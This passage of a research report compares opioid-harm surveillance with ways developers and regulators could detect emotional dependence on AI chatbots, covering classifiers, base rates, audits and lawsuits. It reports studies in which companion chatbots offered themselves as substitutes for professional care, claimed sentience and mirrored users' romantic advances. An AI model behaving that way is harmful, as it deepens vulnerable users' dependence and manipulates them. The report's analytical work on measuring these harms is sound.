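The warning signals also differed by site. The odds that a fentanyl post mentioned death were about five times as high on social media as on blogs and forums, while addiction came up more often on blogs and forums. A system that monitored only Twitter would have collected many posts about deaths and far fewer from people struggling to stop. The researchers could not collect posts from sites that required a password, including Bluelight, a well-known drug forum.

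### The signals compared

| Signal | What it recorded | Delay | Denominator | Owner | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the FDA | Suspected harms | 15 days to a year for makers' reports | None | FDA | 1995: a lack of MS Contin reports reassured the FDA about OxyContin |
| Emergency visits | Drug-related visits in 21 metropolitan areas | About a year | None for users of a drug | Federal government | Around 2000: no estimates for the rural areas where OxyContin abuse began |
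| Poison-centre calls | Suspected poisonings, by product | An hour; quarterly in RADARS | Population or patients supplied, in RADARS | Poison centres and RADARS | 2006–07: calls matched state differences in methadone deaths |
| Treatment surveys | Drugs used and reasons for use | Three months after each quarter | Population or patients supplied | RADARS | After 2010: revealed a shift towards heroin |
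| Sales and distribution | Prescriptions and amounts shipped | Days to months for Purdue's data | Can serve as one | Makers, data firms and the DEA | By 2003: the DEA had granted less oxycodone than Purdue requested |
| Death records | Causes of death | About four years | Population | State and federal health agencies | 2006–07: oxycodone deaths had no separate code |
| Online forums | Unprompted accounts of drug use | Almost none | None | Website owners; many posts are public | 1996: Purdue found talk of MS Contin abuse and kept promoting slow release as safer |
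| Makers' files | Sales visits, complaints and prescribing | Almost none | Prescriptions | Makers | 1997–99: 117 sales notes mentioned street value, crushing or snorting |

### Missing signals and ignored ones

Some failures happened because nobody had collected the necessary information. No national system could estimate OxyContin abuse in rural counties in 1999, and nobody knew how many patients became addicted. The FDA also told GAO that when it approved OxyContin, it had not recognised that people could dissolve the tablets and inject them for an immediate high. Better surveys could have helped with the first two problems, and the FDA could have tested for the third.

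They would not have helped with Purdue's sales notes, which already existed. The company had the information, a financial reason to discount it and, by its own account, no duty to tell the FDA about the Canadian study. The remedy for such a failure is to require companies to disclose this evidence, or to give someone without a stake in sales access to the files. A regulator that mistakes this problem for a lack of data can spend years building a new database when a company already has the evidence.

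The DEA saw the rise in OxyContin sales and acted, but it lacked the information to decide on the right quota. It needed to know how many of the people taking the drug were benefiting and how many were being harmed, which only a study that followed patients could show.

### The long-term studies and the 2025 label

OxyContin's original label described addiction caused by proper medical treatment as rare, and Purdue's promotional videos put the rate at less than 1% of patients. In July 2001, the FDA added its strongest type of warning and changed the label to state that there were no data to establish the true rate among patients with chronic pain. Only in 2013 did the FDA require the makers of long-acting opioids to investigate the rate, through five long-term studies that the companies formed a consortium to carry out.

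The FDA published the results of the two main studies in July 2025. In the first, researchers recruited patients between 2017 and 2021 who had recently started long-term opioid treatment, and followed them for a year. According to FDA (2025), about 22% began to misuse their medicine, for example by taking it for pain in a way the doctor had not prescribed. About 9% began to abuse it, meaning they took it for a high or another psychological effect.

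The rate of addiction depended on the definition. Under the standard psychiatric criteria for a moderate or severe disorder, it was 5.8% among patients on long-acting opioids and 3.4% in a broader group of long-term users. Stricter criteria mostly counted a symptom only if the patient gave a reason other than pain, since a patient who takes extra tablets for back pain may be undertreated rather than addicted. Under these criteria, the rates were 1.4% and 1.6%.

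Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with Purdue's "less than 1%", although their confidence intervals just include it. These figures also cover only one year, and they don't count as new cases anyone who already met the criteria for addiction at the first interview, after up to three months of treatment. The participants were volunteers, mostly from managed health plans, so the rate among all patients could be higher or lower.

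The second study used insurance records of 220,249 patients who started long-term treatment between 2006 and 2016. Within five years, between 1.4% and 4.1% had an opioid overdose, depending on the insurance programme. The rate was highest among patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. About 17% of first overdoses over the whole study were fatal. Some overdoses may have involved heroin or illegal fentanyl. About 80% of the patients dropped out of the data before the end, often because they changed insurers. The study's method accounts for this only if those who left had about the same risk as those who stayed.

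The FDA's advisers gave mixed advice on whether to put these findings on the label (Sutter 2025, *Opioid Safety*). On 31 July 2025, the FDA required their inclusion. The new labels must give the estimated rates, emphasise that higher doses carry more risk, and drop a phrase about an "extended treatment period" that could imply that evidence supports indefinite use. They must also stress the danger of stopping suddenly, which has led to severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide among dependent patients.

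HCPLive (2025) reported that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary called the change "long-overdue" and said monitoring after approval needed modernising. The advocacy group Public Citizen complained that the agency had still not fully answered its 2012 petition for tighter labels. The National Academies noted in 2017 that companies often finish required studies late or not at all. But the wait for these results was unusually harmful because doctors wrote millions of opioid prescriptions in the meantime without a reliable estimate of the risk.

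Neither study had a comparison group of similar patients who did not take opioids, and neither measured how much long-term pain relief the drugs gave. The FDA acknowledged that adequate controlled studies of long-term effectiveness did not exist. It has required a separate randomised trial to compare the benefits of long-term use with its risks.

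## How can a developer detect dependence in its own data?

A chatbot company normally stores what each user wrote, what the chatbot replied and when, which is a much better record than the scattered sales notes and police reports that contained Purdue's warnings. With these records, the company can probably tell whether dependence is becoming more common, but it cannot yet identify dependent users reliably enough to restrict them individually. The evidence comes from usage logs, classifiers run on conversations, and questionnaires that the developer links to the logs with users' consent.

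### Usage logs

Usage logs are the easiest evidence to obtain. A developer can use timestamps to work out how many hours someone spends with the chatbot, how many of those fall between midnight and five in the morning, and whether either figure has risen over several months. Logs can also contain signs of failed attempts to stop, such as a user deleting and reinstalling the app three times in a month. This pattern is probably the most informative, because difficulty cutting back is part of what dependence means.

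All of these patterns can have innocent explanations. A nurse on night shifts may use the chatbot at 3 a.m., and people may cancel subscriptions to save money. Logs also cover only one product, so a developer cannot use them to detect substitution.

A developer can use hours of use to decide where to look. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) found that total time spent predicted emotional engagement with ChatGPT better than anything else it examined. But a ranking by hours would put a programmer who works with ChatGPT all day above a widower who talks to it for 40 minutes each night and has stopped ringing his children. Total hours can also rise without any change in dependence, for example when a product adds a voice mode.

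### How OpenAI classified emotional conversations

A developer has to look at what the programmer and the widower talk about to tell them apart. Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and MIT, built 25 classifiers for this. Each is a prompt containing a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or another pet name in its last message. A language model answers yes, no or unsure.

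Five broad classifiers first check the conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of them gives a positive result, the system runs the related narrower classifiers. Twelve of these concern the user's messages (for example, seeking support or expressing affection), six concern the chatbot's, and two concern an exchange between them. Most conversations have little emotional content, so this two-step process saves a lot of computing.

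The researchers applied the system to more than three million voice conversations from randomly chosen users and from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. They then looked closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of these people set off a typical classifier rarely or never. The classifiers fired regularly for the top tenth, and for a few users they fired in more than half of their conversations. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar concentration on companion apps, where five of 114 conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed behaviour linked to overreliance.

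Phang and colleagues also followed individual power users for up to three months. For each user and each classifier, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered the classifier. A rising line suggests escalation. Most lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group of users. The data could not show whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the increase.

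The classifiers seem to pick up something real. Among about 400 users who also answered a survey, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered more of them. However, the researchers had checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples. Fiction also makes detection harder, because a declaration of love may belong to a character. Nguyen and colleagues had to remove 41 of their 155 donated transcripts by hand because they were pure storytelling.

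### OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how common emotional dependence is. The company estimates that roughly 0.15% of weekly users show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT", and that such signs appear in 0.03% of messages. *Who's in Charge?* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

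OpenAI based the estimate on a detailed guide to what worrying conversations look like, which it calls a taxonomy, and had outside experts review its definitions. The guide separates healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is close to emotional dependence, but the figure counts possible signs of it, not confirmed cases. A weekly figure also counts people who relied on ChatGPT for a few days after a break-up together with people who have done so for a year. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers could change significantly as its definitions and methods improved.

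More recent figures measure how often people ask chatbots for advice, but asking whether to take a job, for example, is not a sign of dependence. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of a *New York Times* report. The University of Michigan reports that Anthropic found about 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal advice. An earlier Anthropic study, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional or personal, with companionship and roleplay together making up less than 0.5%. Much of the difference between these figures probably comes from how each source defines its categories.

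*Who's in Charge?* contains Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's estimate. The study used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It classed reliance as moderate if the user had difficulty functioning without the AI and was distressed when it was unavailable, and as severe if the user could not function without it. The researchers grouped 3,850 moderate or severe cases into clusters. If they left none out, these cases made up about 0.26% of the sample. That percentage isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% because it counts conversations instead of users and includes practical reliance, such as asking whether to shower or eat first.

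*Who's in Charge?* also reports that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Both companies studied general assistants. Anthropic warns that products built for roleplay or companionship may show very different patterns, so neither figure is a good estimate for Replika or Character.AI.

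### Why most flags would be wrong

When a condition is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags people who don't have it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are truly dependent. A classifier catches 90% of them and clears 99% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the flags are right. In general:

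share of flags that are right = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the share of users who are dependent, *s* is the share of dependent users the classifier flags, and *c* is the share of other users it does not flag.

The error rates in this example are illustrative, and OpenAI's 0.15% is itself a classifier's output, so the true share could be quite different. If 0.15% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, the system's false-alarm rate must be far below 1%, or it would have flagged many more people. But even if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users and caught 90% of the dependent ones, the true rate would be about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease but did not publish error rates with its estimate.

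A classifier this imprecise can still track trends. If true dependence in the example doubled to 0.3%, the number of flags would rise from 11,335 to 12,670. That 12% increase is far larger than chance would produce among a million users, so the developer would notice it without knowing which flagged users were dependent.

This works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant. An increase from 1% to 1.13% would produce the same rise in flags with no change in dependence. A chattier new model could cause that, as could a trend of jokingly calling ChatGPT "my boyfriend". A careful developer would therefore have people label a fresh sample of conversations whenever the chatbot changed, and run the old and new classifiers side by side whenever the classifier changed.

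How much a false alarm matters to individuals depends on how the company responds. Suggesting to 9,985 people that they ring a friend is mildly annoying, but locking them out of a product they enjoy or alerting their parents is much worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic one.

A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would again flag 1,215 of the dependent users and about 100 of the others, so 92% of the users flagged by both tests would be dependent. Two language models reading the same transcript will not make independent errors, because a convincing love story may well mislead both. Asking users a few questions about sleep and friends would be a better second test.

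### Two detectors built for the purpose

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a taxonomy of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. They tested whether three open-weight language models could spot the 14 behaviours in the 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika. They scored each detector mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases caught):

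F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of model and prompt detected 12 of the 14 behaviours well enough to meet the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. Its F1 was 0.78 for turning to the AI for comfort and 0.96 for claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs, though the second figure is based on just 16 examples from five conversations.

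The detectors' two failures matter because they involved some of the clearest signs of dependence, namely saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and compulsively returning to the chatbot. The data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second. Compulsive return is also hard to see in a transcript but much easier to see in usage logs, which is a good reason to use both.

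These scores would not carry over to real use. The test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives, but only 1.4% of users' messages in the full data showed the comfort-seeking behaviour. If precision and recall were both 0.78 in the test, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the negatives. At a rate of 1.4%, only about 17% of its flags would be right. The real figure could be higher, because half of the negatives were deliberately difficult. It could also be lower, because the researchers chose the best combination using the same conversations they scored it on. The detectors could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live system could not do.

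*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested a check designed to run during a conversation. After every message, Claude read the conversation so far and judged five separate times whether it showed a parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided attachment. The test used 30 invented conversations, of which ten were parasocial, ten showed a chatbot that was merely sycophantic, and ten were ordinary.

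| Votes needed to block | Parasocial (of 10) | Sycophantic (of 10) | Ordinary (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three or more | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Any one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The unanimous rule made no errors here, but the sample was very small. Zero false alarms in 20 conversations is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high for a condition that affects one user in several hundred. Claude also wrote the conversations, so they were probably more clear-cut than real ones. The check blocked one of them on the user's opening message, which complained about the media and called the chatbot the only source they now trusted, although people say similar things about their favourite podcast.

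The check was prone to flagging flattery as attachment, so a developer that made its chatbot less sycophantic might see fewer flags even if users were just as dependent. The check also used about ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chatbot. Running it on every message would be expensive, but running it on a random sample would be affordable.

### Questionnaires linked to logs

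A developer needs a questionnaire to ask users directly whether they have lost sleep, dropped friends or tried to stop. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, reports at least seven such questionnaires, each supported by only a few studies.

Published scales for AI dependence measure different things. The 20 items in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cover loss of control, withdrawal, mood change and negative effects. This is close to emotional dependence, but the study tested the scale only on Chinese students. A five-item scale used in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* includes an item on whether the person has tried to cut down and failed. By contrast, the relationship items in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large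 Language Models Dependency* (2026) include sharing details of one's private life with the AI and feeling less alone because of it, so a contented user with plenty of friends could score highly on them.

The scales do well on conventional statistics. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a critical review, reports internal consistency of 0.87 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 1, for widely used ones. This means people answer a scale's items consistently, but the items can still measure the wrong thing. A company would need to know whether scores predict later outcomes before acting on them, and the review calls for more evidence that they do. Dagnino and colleagues found that most existing studies collect data at only one point in time, so they can't provide that evidence.

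There is also no agreed score at which someone counts as dependent. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, for instance, has no clinical cut-off. A company that sets its own cut-off therefore largely determines the prevalence it reports. The measured rate of opioid addiction, for example, fell from 5.8% to 1.4% under stricter criteria.

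The users who answer a survey may not represent all users. Phang and colleagues showed users an 11-question survey in a pop-up and linked the answers to their accounts. They received 4,076 responses, but the pop-up appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode they were studying had launched on phones. Dependent users may also be much more or less willing than others to talk about the chatbot.

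Sending questionnaires at random would be inefficient. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 dependent people. A developer should instead survey flagged users much more heavily, then weight the answers to match the whole user base. In the earlier example, 2,000 completed questionnaires from flagged users would include about 240 dependent people, enough to estimate fairly well what share of flags are correct. Dependent users whom the classifier misses are far harder to find, because they make up only about one in 6,600 unflagged users. Even 20,000 completed questionnaires from unflagged users would include only about three.

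### Privacy

To detect dependence, a company has to examine some of the most intimate conversations people have. OpenAI's study limited the intrusion by running classifiers automatically, so that no employee read the conversations, and by keeping only the resulting labels. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which a model summarises groups of similar conversations so that analysts see patterns instead of individuals.

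Analysing conversations without linking them to users is more private, but it makes dependence harder to detect. OpenAI tied its labels to user accounts, so it could see change over time. Anthropic's 2025 study did not analyse individual users, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. *Who's in Charge?* also analysed only single conversations, for privacy reasons. In such an analysis, a person who opens a new chat every night for six months appears as about 180 separate conversations, each of which may show no sign of dependence.

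A developer therefore probably has to follow some users over time and label those who seem dependent. A list of the users most attached to a product is valuable to anyone who wants to sell them more of it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could keep such labels as permanent profiles or use them to increase engagement. The developer could reduce this risk by deleting labels after a fixed period, keeping them from staff who work on growth, and telling users about the monitoring. It could also follow only a random sample of users, which is enough for tracking trends.

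### When the company defines the problem

A company that profits from heavy use has a reason to define dependence narrowly, and small differences in the definition can change the result a lot. OpenAI's method is still developing, and the company says that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, so a lower figure next year might reflect a new definition. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. That measure counts replies that break OpenAI's own guidelines, and it could fall without any change in the number of dependent users.

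The usual commercial measures can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users gave these a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that used ratings to judge whether users were doing well could end up training its chatbot to make the problem worse.

Some disagreement would remain even if nobody had a financial interest. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Independent researchers are also hard to find in a small field. One of the Nguyen study's two supervisors sits on OpenAI's expert council on wellbeing, as the paper discloses.

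Publishing the method lets others check it. OpenAI has released the prompts for its 25 classifiers, and *Who's in Charge?* has released its prompts too. Outsiders can run these on their own data, but they still need audits to check what a company found in its conversations. When disclosure is voluntary, a company with a sensitive classifier will also report more dependence than a competitor that barely looks for it, and most readers will conclude that the first company's product is more dangerous.

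## What can regulators and researchers see from outside the company?

Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves and collect accounts of serious harm from users, clinicians and courts. They can't yet tell how many people are emotionally dependent on any particular chatbot, because nobody outside the companies has both a systematic count of cases and a good estimate of how many people use it.

### Audits with simulated users

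Researchers can audit a chatbot without the company's help. They have a language model play a user, let it talk to the chatbot, and grade the replies. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared six products this way, mostly on behalf of a Singapore government agency. Because they tested three Character.AI characters, there were eight configurations. Each had 120 conversations of 20 turns with invented users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a harmful belief or taking the place of human contact.

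| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Grok's result suggests that regulators shouldn't treat general assistants as safe merely because their makers don't sell them as companions. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations. Companion apps often offered themselves as a substitute for professional care, which is the finding most relevant to dependence. They did so about twice per conversation when the user was having suicidal thoughts and almost six times when the user was planning suicide.

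Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check GPT-5.4's labels, so its error rate is unknown. The labels may also be biased towards GPT-5.5, which comes from the same maker. A modest bias could change whether GPT-5.5 or Claude ranks higher, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 85%.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) covers addiction and five other conditions, including psychosis and suicide. The researchers turned 18 reported cases of severe harm, three of them involving addiction, into 2,160 scenarios and ran them on four models. Of the replies that a fifth model classified, it labelled about 37% as making harm more likely. That figure combines all six conditions, so it isn't a rate for addiction.

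### Why these tests do not measure dependence

Tests with simulated users cannot measure real effects such as lost sleep or dropped friendships. In the addiction scenarios, the user's messages followed a set course from heavy use, through failed attempts to quit, to severe impairment, whatever the chatbot replied. The judge also assessed each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, although dependence builds up over many conversations.

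Audits of this kind measure how much a chatbot's behaviour encourages reliance, but more of that behaviour does not always lead to more dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people did not grow most attached to the warmest model. A clingy chatbot could therefore score worse in an audit than a subtler one and still leave fewer people attached to it. Researchers would need to compare audit scores with outcomes in real users before a regulator could treat a bad score as evidence of dependence.

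It also matters whether auditors test the app itself or only the model behind it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers almost never test the apps people actually use. They usually query the model through a developer interface, which may lack the app's instructions and its memory of earlier chats. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the public products. Their test is probably most useful as a routine check, since a regulator could run the same conversations after every update to see whether the chatbot had become more possessive.

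### Conversations that users donate

Real conversations are better evidence of how chatbots treat people, but outsiders see only the ones that users agree to share. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 145 conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users, along with 386 from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 over four weeks. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as inner distress or a strongly held belief, and chatbots' replies into seven types. They then estimated how likely a chatbot is to give each type of reply when the user is in each state.

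When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical support such as advice. Replika was 22 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to ask a follow-up question. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. The researchers see this as a loss of useful friction, but GPT-4.1 also remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had less to ask.

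The donors chose which conversations to hand over, and they may have withheld the most embarrassing ones, which could be the most relevant to dependence. The researchers also discarded 408 of the 553 donated transcripts because they were too short or consisted of role-play unconnected to the user's real life. The GPT-4.1 users had joined a study, while the others were already using companion apps, so some of the differences between products may come from differences between their users.

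*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead used logs from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of these people came from a support group, and journalists referred some others. The Stanford-led team kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as a belief that the user had worked out how to travel faster than light. This left 19 people and 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

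Delusion is a different harm from dependence, but all 19 users also expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

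In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot presented itself as sentient, but the study has no comparison group of unharmed users. This behaviour would be a strong warning sign if it occurred with 30% of equally heavy users who came to no harm, but would hardly distinguish the two groups if it occurred with 90% of them. The logs also cannot be used to estimate how common such spirals are, because the number of users from whom the 19 came is unknown.

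Researchers can also replay donated logs to newer models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 589 conversation histories from 18 users and asked each model for the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behaviour than the original chatbots had, including GPT-4o, which had produced most of the original replies. The researchers had picked these conversations because they went badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if the model hadn't changed. The replay also left out the app's memory and hidden instructions. A company that compared its new model with the original transcripts would therefore overstate its progress.

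### Posts about dependence

Online posts are easier to collect than logs. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) studied 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. A language model assigned each post one main theme, placing 176 posts under addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, and 153 under relapse, recovery and support. The second group is probably more informative about dependence.

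The study reports the addiction theme as 14.85% of posts, which implies a base of about 1,185 posts, roughly half the full collection. The percentage would mean little in any case, because it depends on the mix of forums. Many posts on r/AIDangers are about AI destroying humanity, and adding more of them would lower the percentage even if just as many people were addicted. The study also gives no information on the writers' age or sex. Like the opioid forums, these forums are useful for learning what users complain about but unreliable for estimating how many users are affected.

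### Complaints, clinicians and surveys

Users can complain to consumer-protection agencies, and several organisations keep databases of AI incidents. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository about Character.AI chatbots behaving in a predatory way towards "users posing as minors". That entry is a reason to investigate, but it concerns people pretending to be children, so it doesn't show how many children were harmed. An entry can cover one person or thousands, so the number of entries mostly shows how much attention a product has received.

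The press has the same bias towards dramatic cases. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. A reporter is much less likely to write about someone who has stopped seeing friends.

Clinicians see less dramatic cases, but only among people who seek care. Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The review would miss patients whose psychiatrists didn't ask about chatbots. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. The share of patients who do this could be far smaller, and using a chatbot this way isn't necessarily dependence.

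Representative surveys avoid most of these biases and can estimate what share of users is affected, but their samples are small. If OpenAI's 0.15% were the true rate of dependence, the roughly 2,500 chatbot users in the Pew survey of American adults would include about four dependent people. A survey can track loneliness or heavy use among users fairly cheaply, but it would have to be many times larger to track a condition this rare.

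### Is there anywhere to report harm?

In 2026, companion chatbots appear to have no dedicated system for reporting adverse events comparable to the FDA's database for drugs. JCOTS lists incident reporting among the things commercial chatbots lack, and the few state laws that require companies to report anything are limited. The FDA takes reports from patients and clinicians about medical devices, including some software, but most companion chatbots are not sold as medical devices.

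The closest substitute is a voluntary collection run by SPIRALS, a Stanford research group, which invites anyone who has had a harmful experience with a chatbot to describe it and, if they wish, upload the conversation. This is useful for research, but companies don't have to contribute and the group cannot demand missing records. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised records of adverse events and of borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm. The borderline cases would help supply the comparison group that their own study lacked.

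A reporting system would also need a denominator, and the choice of denominator could change the rate a lot. Suppose that American adults sent in 500 reports of dependence in a year. About half of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States use chatbots, so the rate would be about 1 in 270,000 users. But only 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. If all the reports came from that group, the rate would be about 1 in 22,000 companionship users. Both rates would probably be far too low, because most people who are harmed never report it.

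Surveys can provide rough national figures on chatbot use. To compare products or versions, a regulator would need companies' counts of active users by month, age group and model. Without those counts, it could still use disproportionality analysis, which compares the share of each chatbot's reports that mention a given harm. This method would be as vulnerable to publicity as it is for drugs.

### What lawsuits reveal, and when

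Lawsuits start after someone has been harmed and can take years, but a court can make a company hand over documents that no researcher could obtain. A criminal investigation uncovered Purdue's sales notes about crushing and snorting OxyContin. Settlements can end a case before a trial makes such documents public.

The best-known case against Character.AI ended in a settlement. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. The court dismissed Garcia's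 case that October, two years after she filed it.

The company filed for bankruptcy the same month. Kentucky's attorney general has sued it, alleging that it collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model. In early December it still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

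*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to state attorneys general, the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Outsiders rarely get such a figure, which emerged through the bankruptcy. It gives them a starting point for estimating what share of users become dependent, although some accounts must be dormant and one person can have several. The attorneys general have asked the court to keep sensitive data, and models trained on it, out of the sale. Deleting the chats would protect the people who wrote them, but it could destroy some of the best evidence on teenage dependence unless investigators first secured a copy.

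The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits against the company, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. By then OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to JCOTS. These are allegations, and even a ruling that a company was liable for a death would not show how often its product causes dependence. Lawyers also tend to take cases with grave and provable harm, so a man who has lost sleep and most of his friends because of a chatbot may be clearly dependent and still have no case worth bringing.

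### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A regulator with the right powers can demand information from companies without waiting for a lawsuit. On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The orders are for a study and are not in themselves an enforcement action.

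The FTC ordered the companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. This is the most useful of its demands, because a full answer should show which companies look for dependence and how. The FTC also asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

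The inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, sent in February 2026, US senators Scott and Gillibrand also raised the risks to older users. The audits give some support for this concern, since Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that models tended to respond worse to simulated elderly users.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the inquiry as of early December 2026. Its comparable study of social media and video companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024, long enough for a chatbot company to replace its model many times. The FTC has also opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency demanded documents about recent safety incidents, so any results may have little to do with companionship.

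## Which changes to a chatbot reduce dependence?

No study appears to have shown that changing a chatbot reduces emotional dependence in the full sense. The best-supported change is to make the chatbot flatter users less and do less to encourage a relationship with them, because randomised trials link those behaviours to reliance and attachment. Reminders that the user is talking to a machine probably do little. Break prompts, limits on particular features and age checks are plausible, but there is little evidence that they work. Developers could test all of these changes on a random share of their users, an option drug regulators rarely have.

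### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that no human is replying and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The theory is that people who keep this in mind will become less attached.

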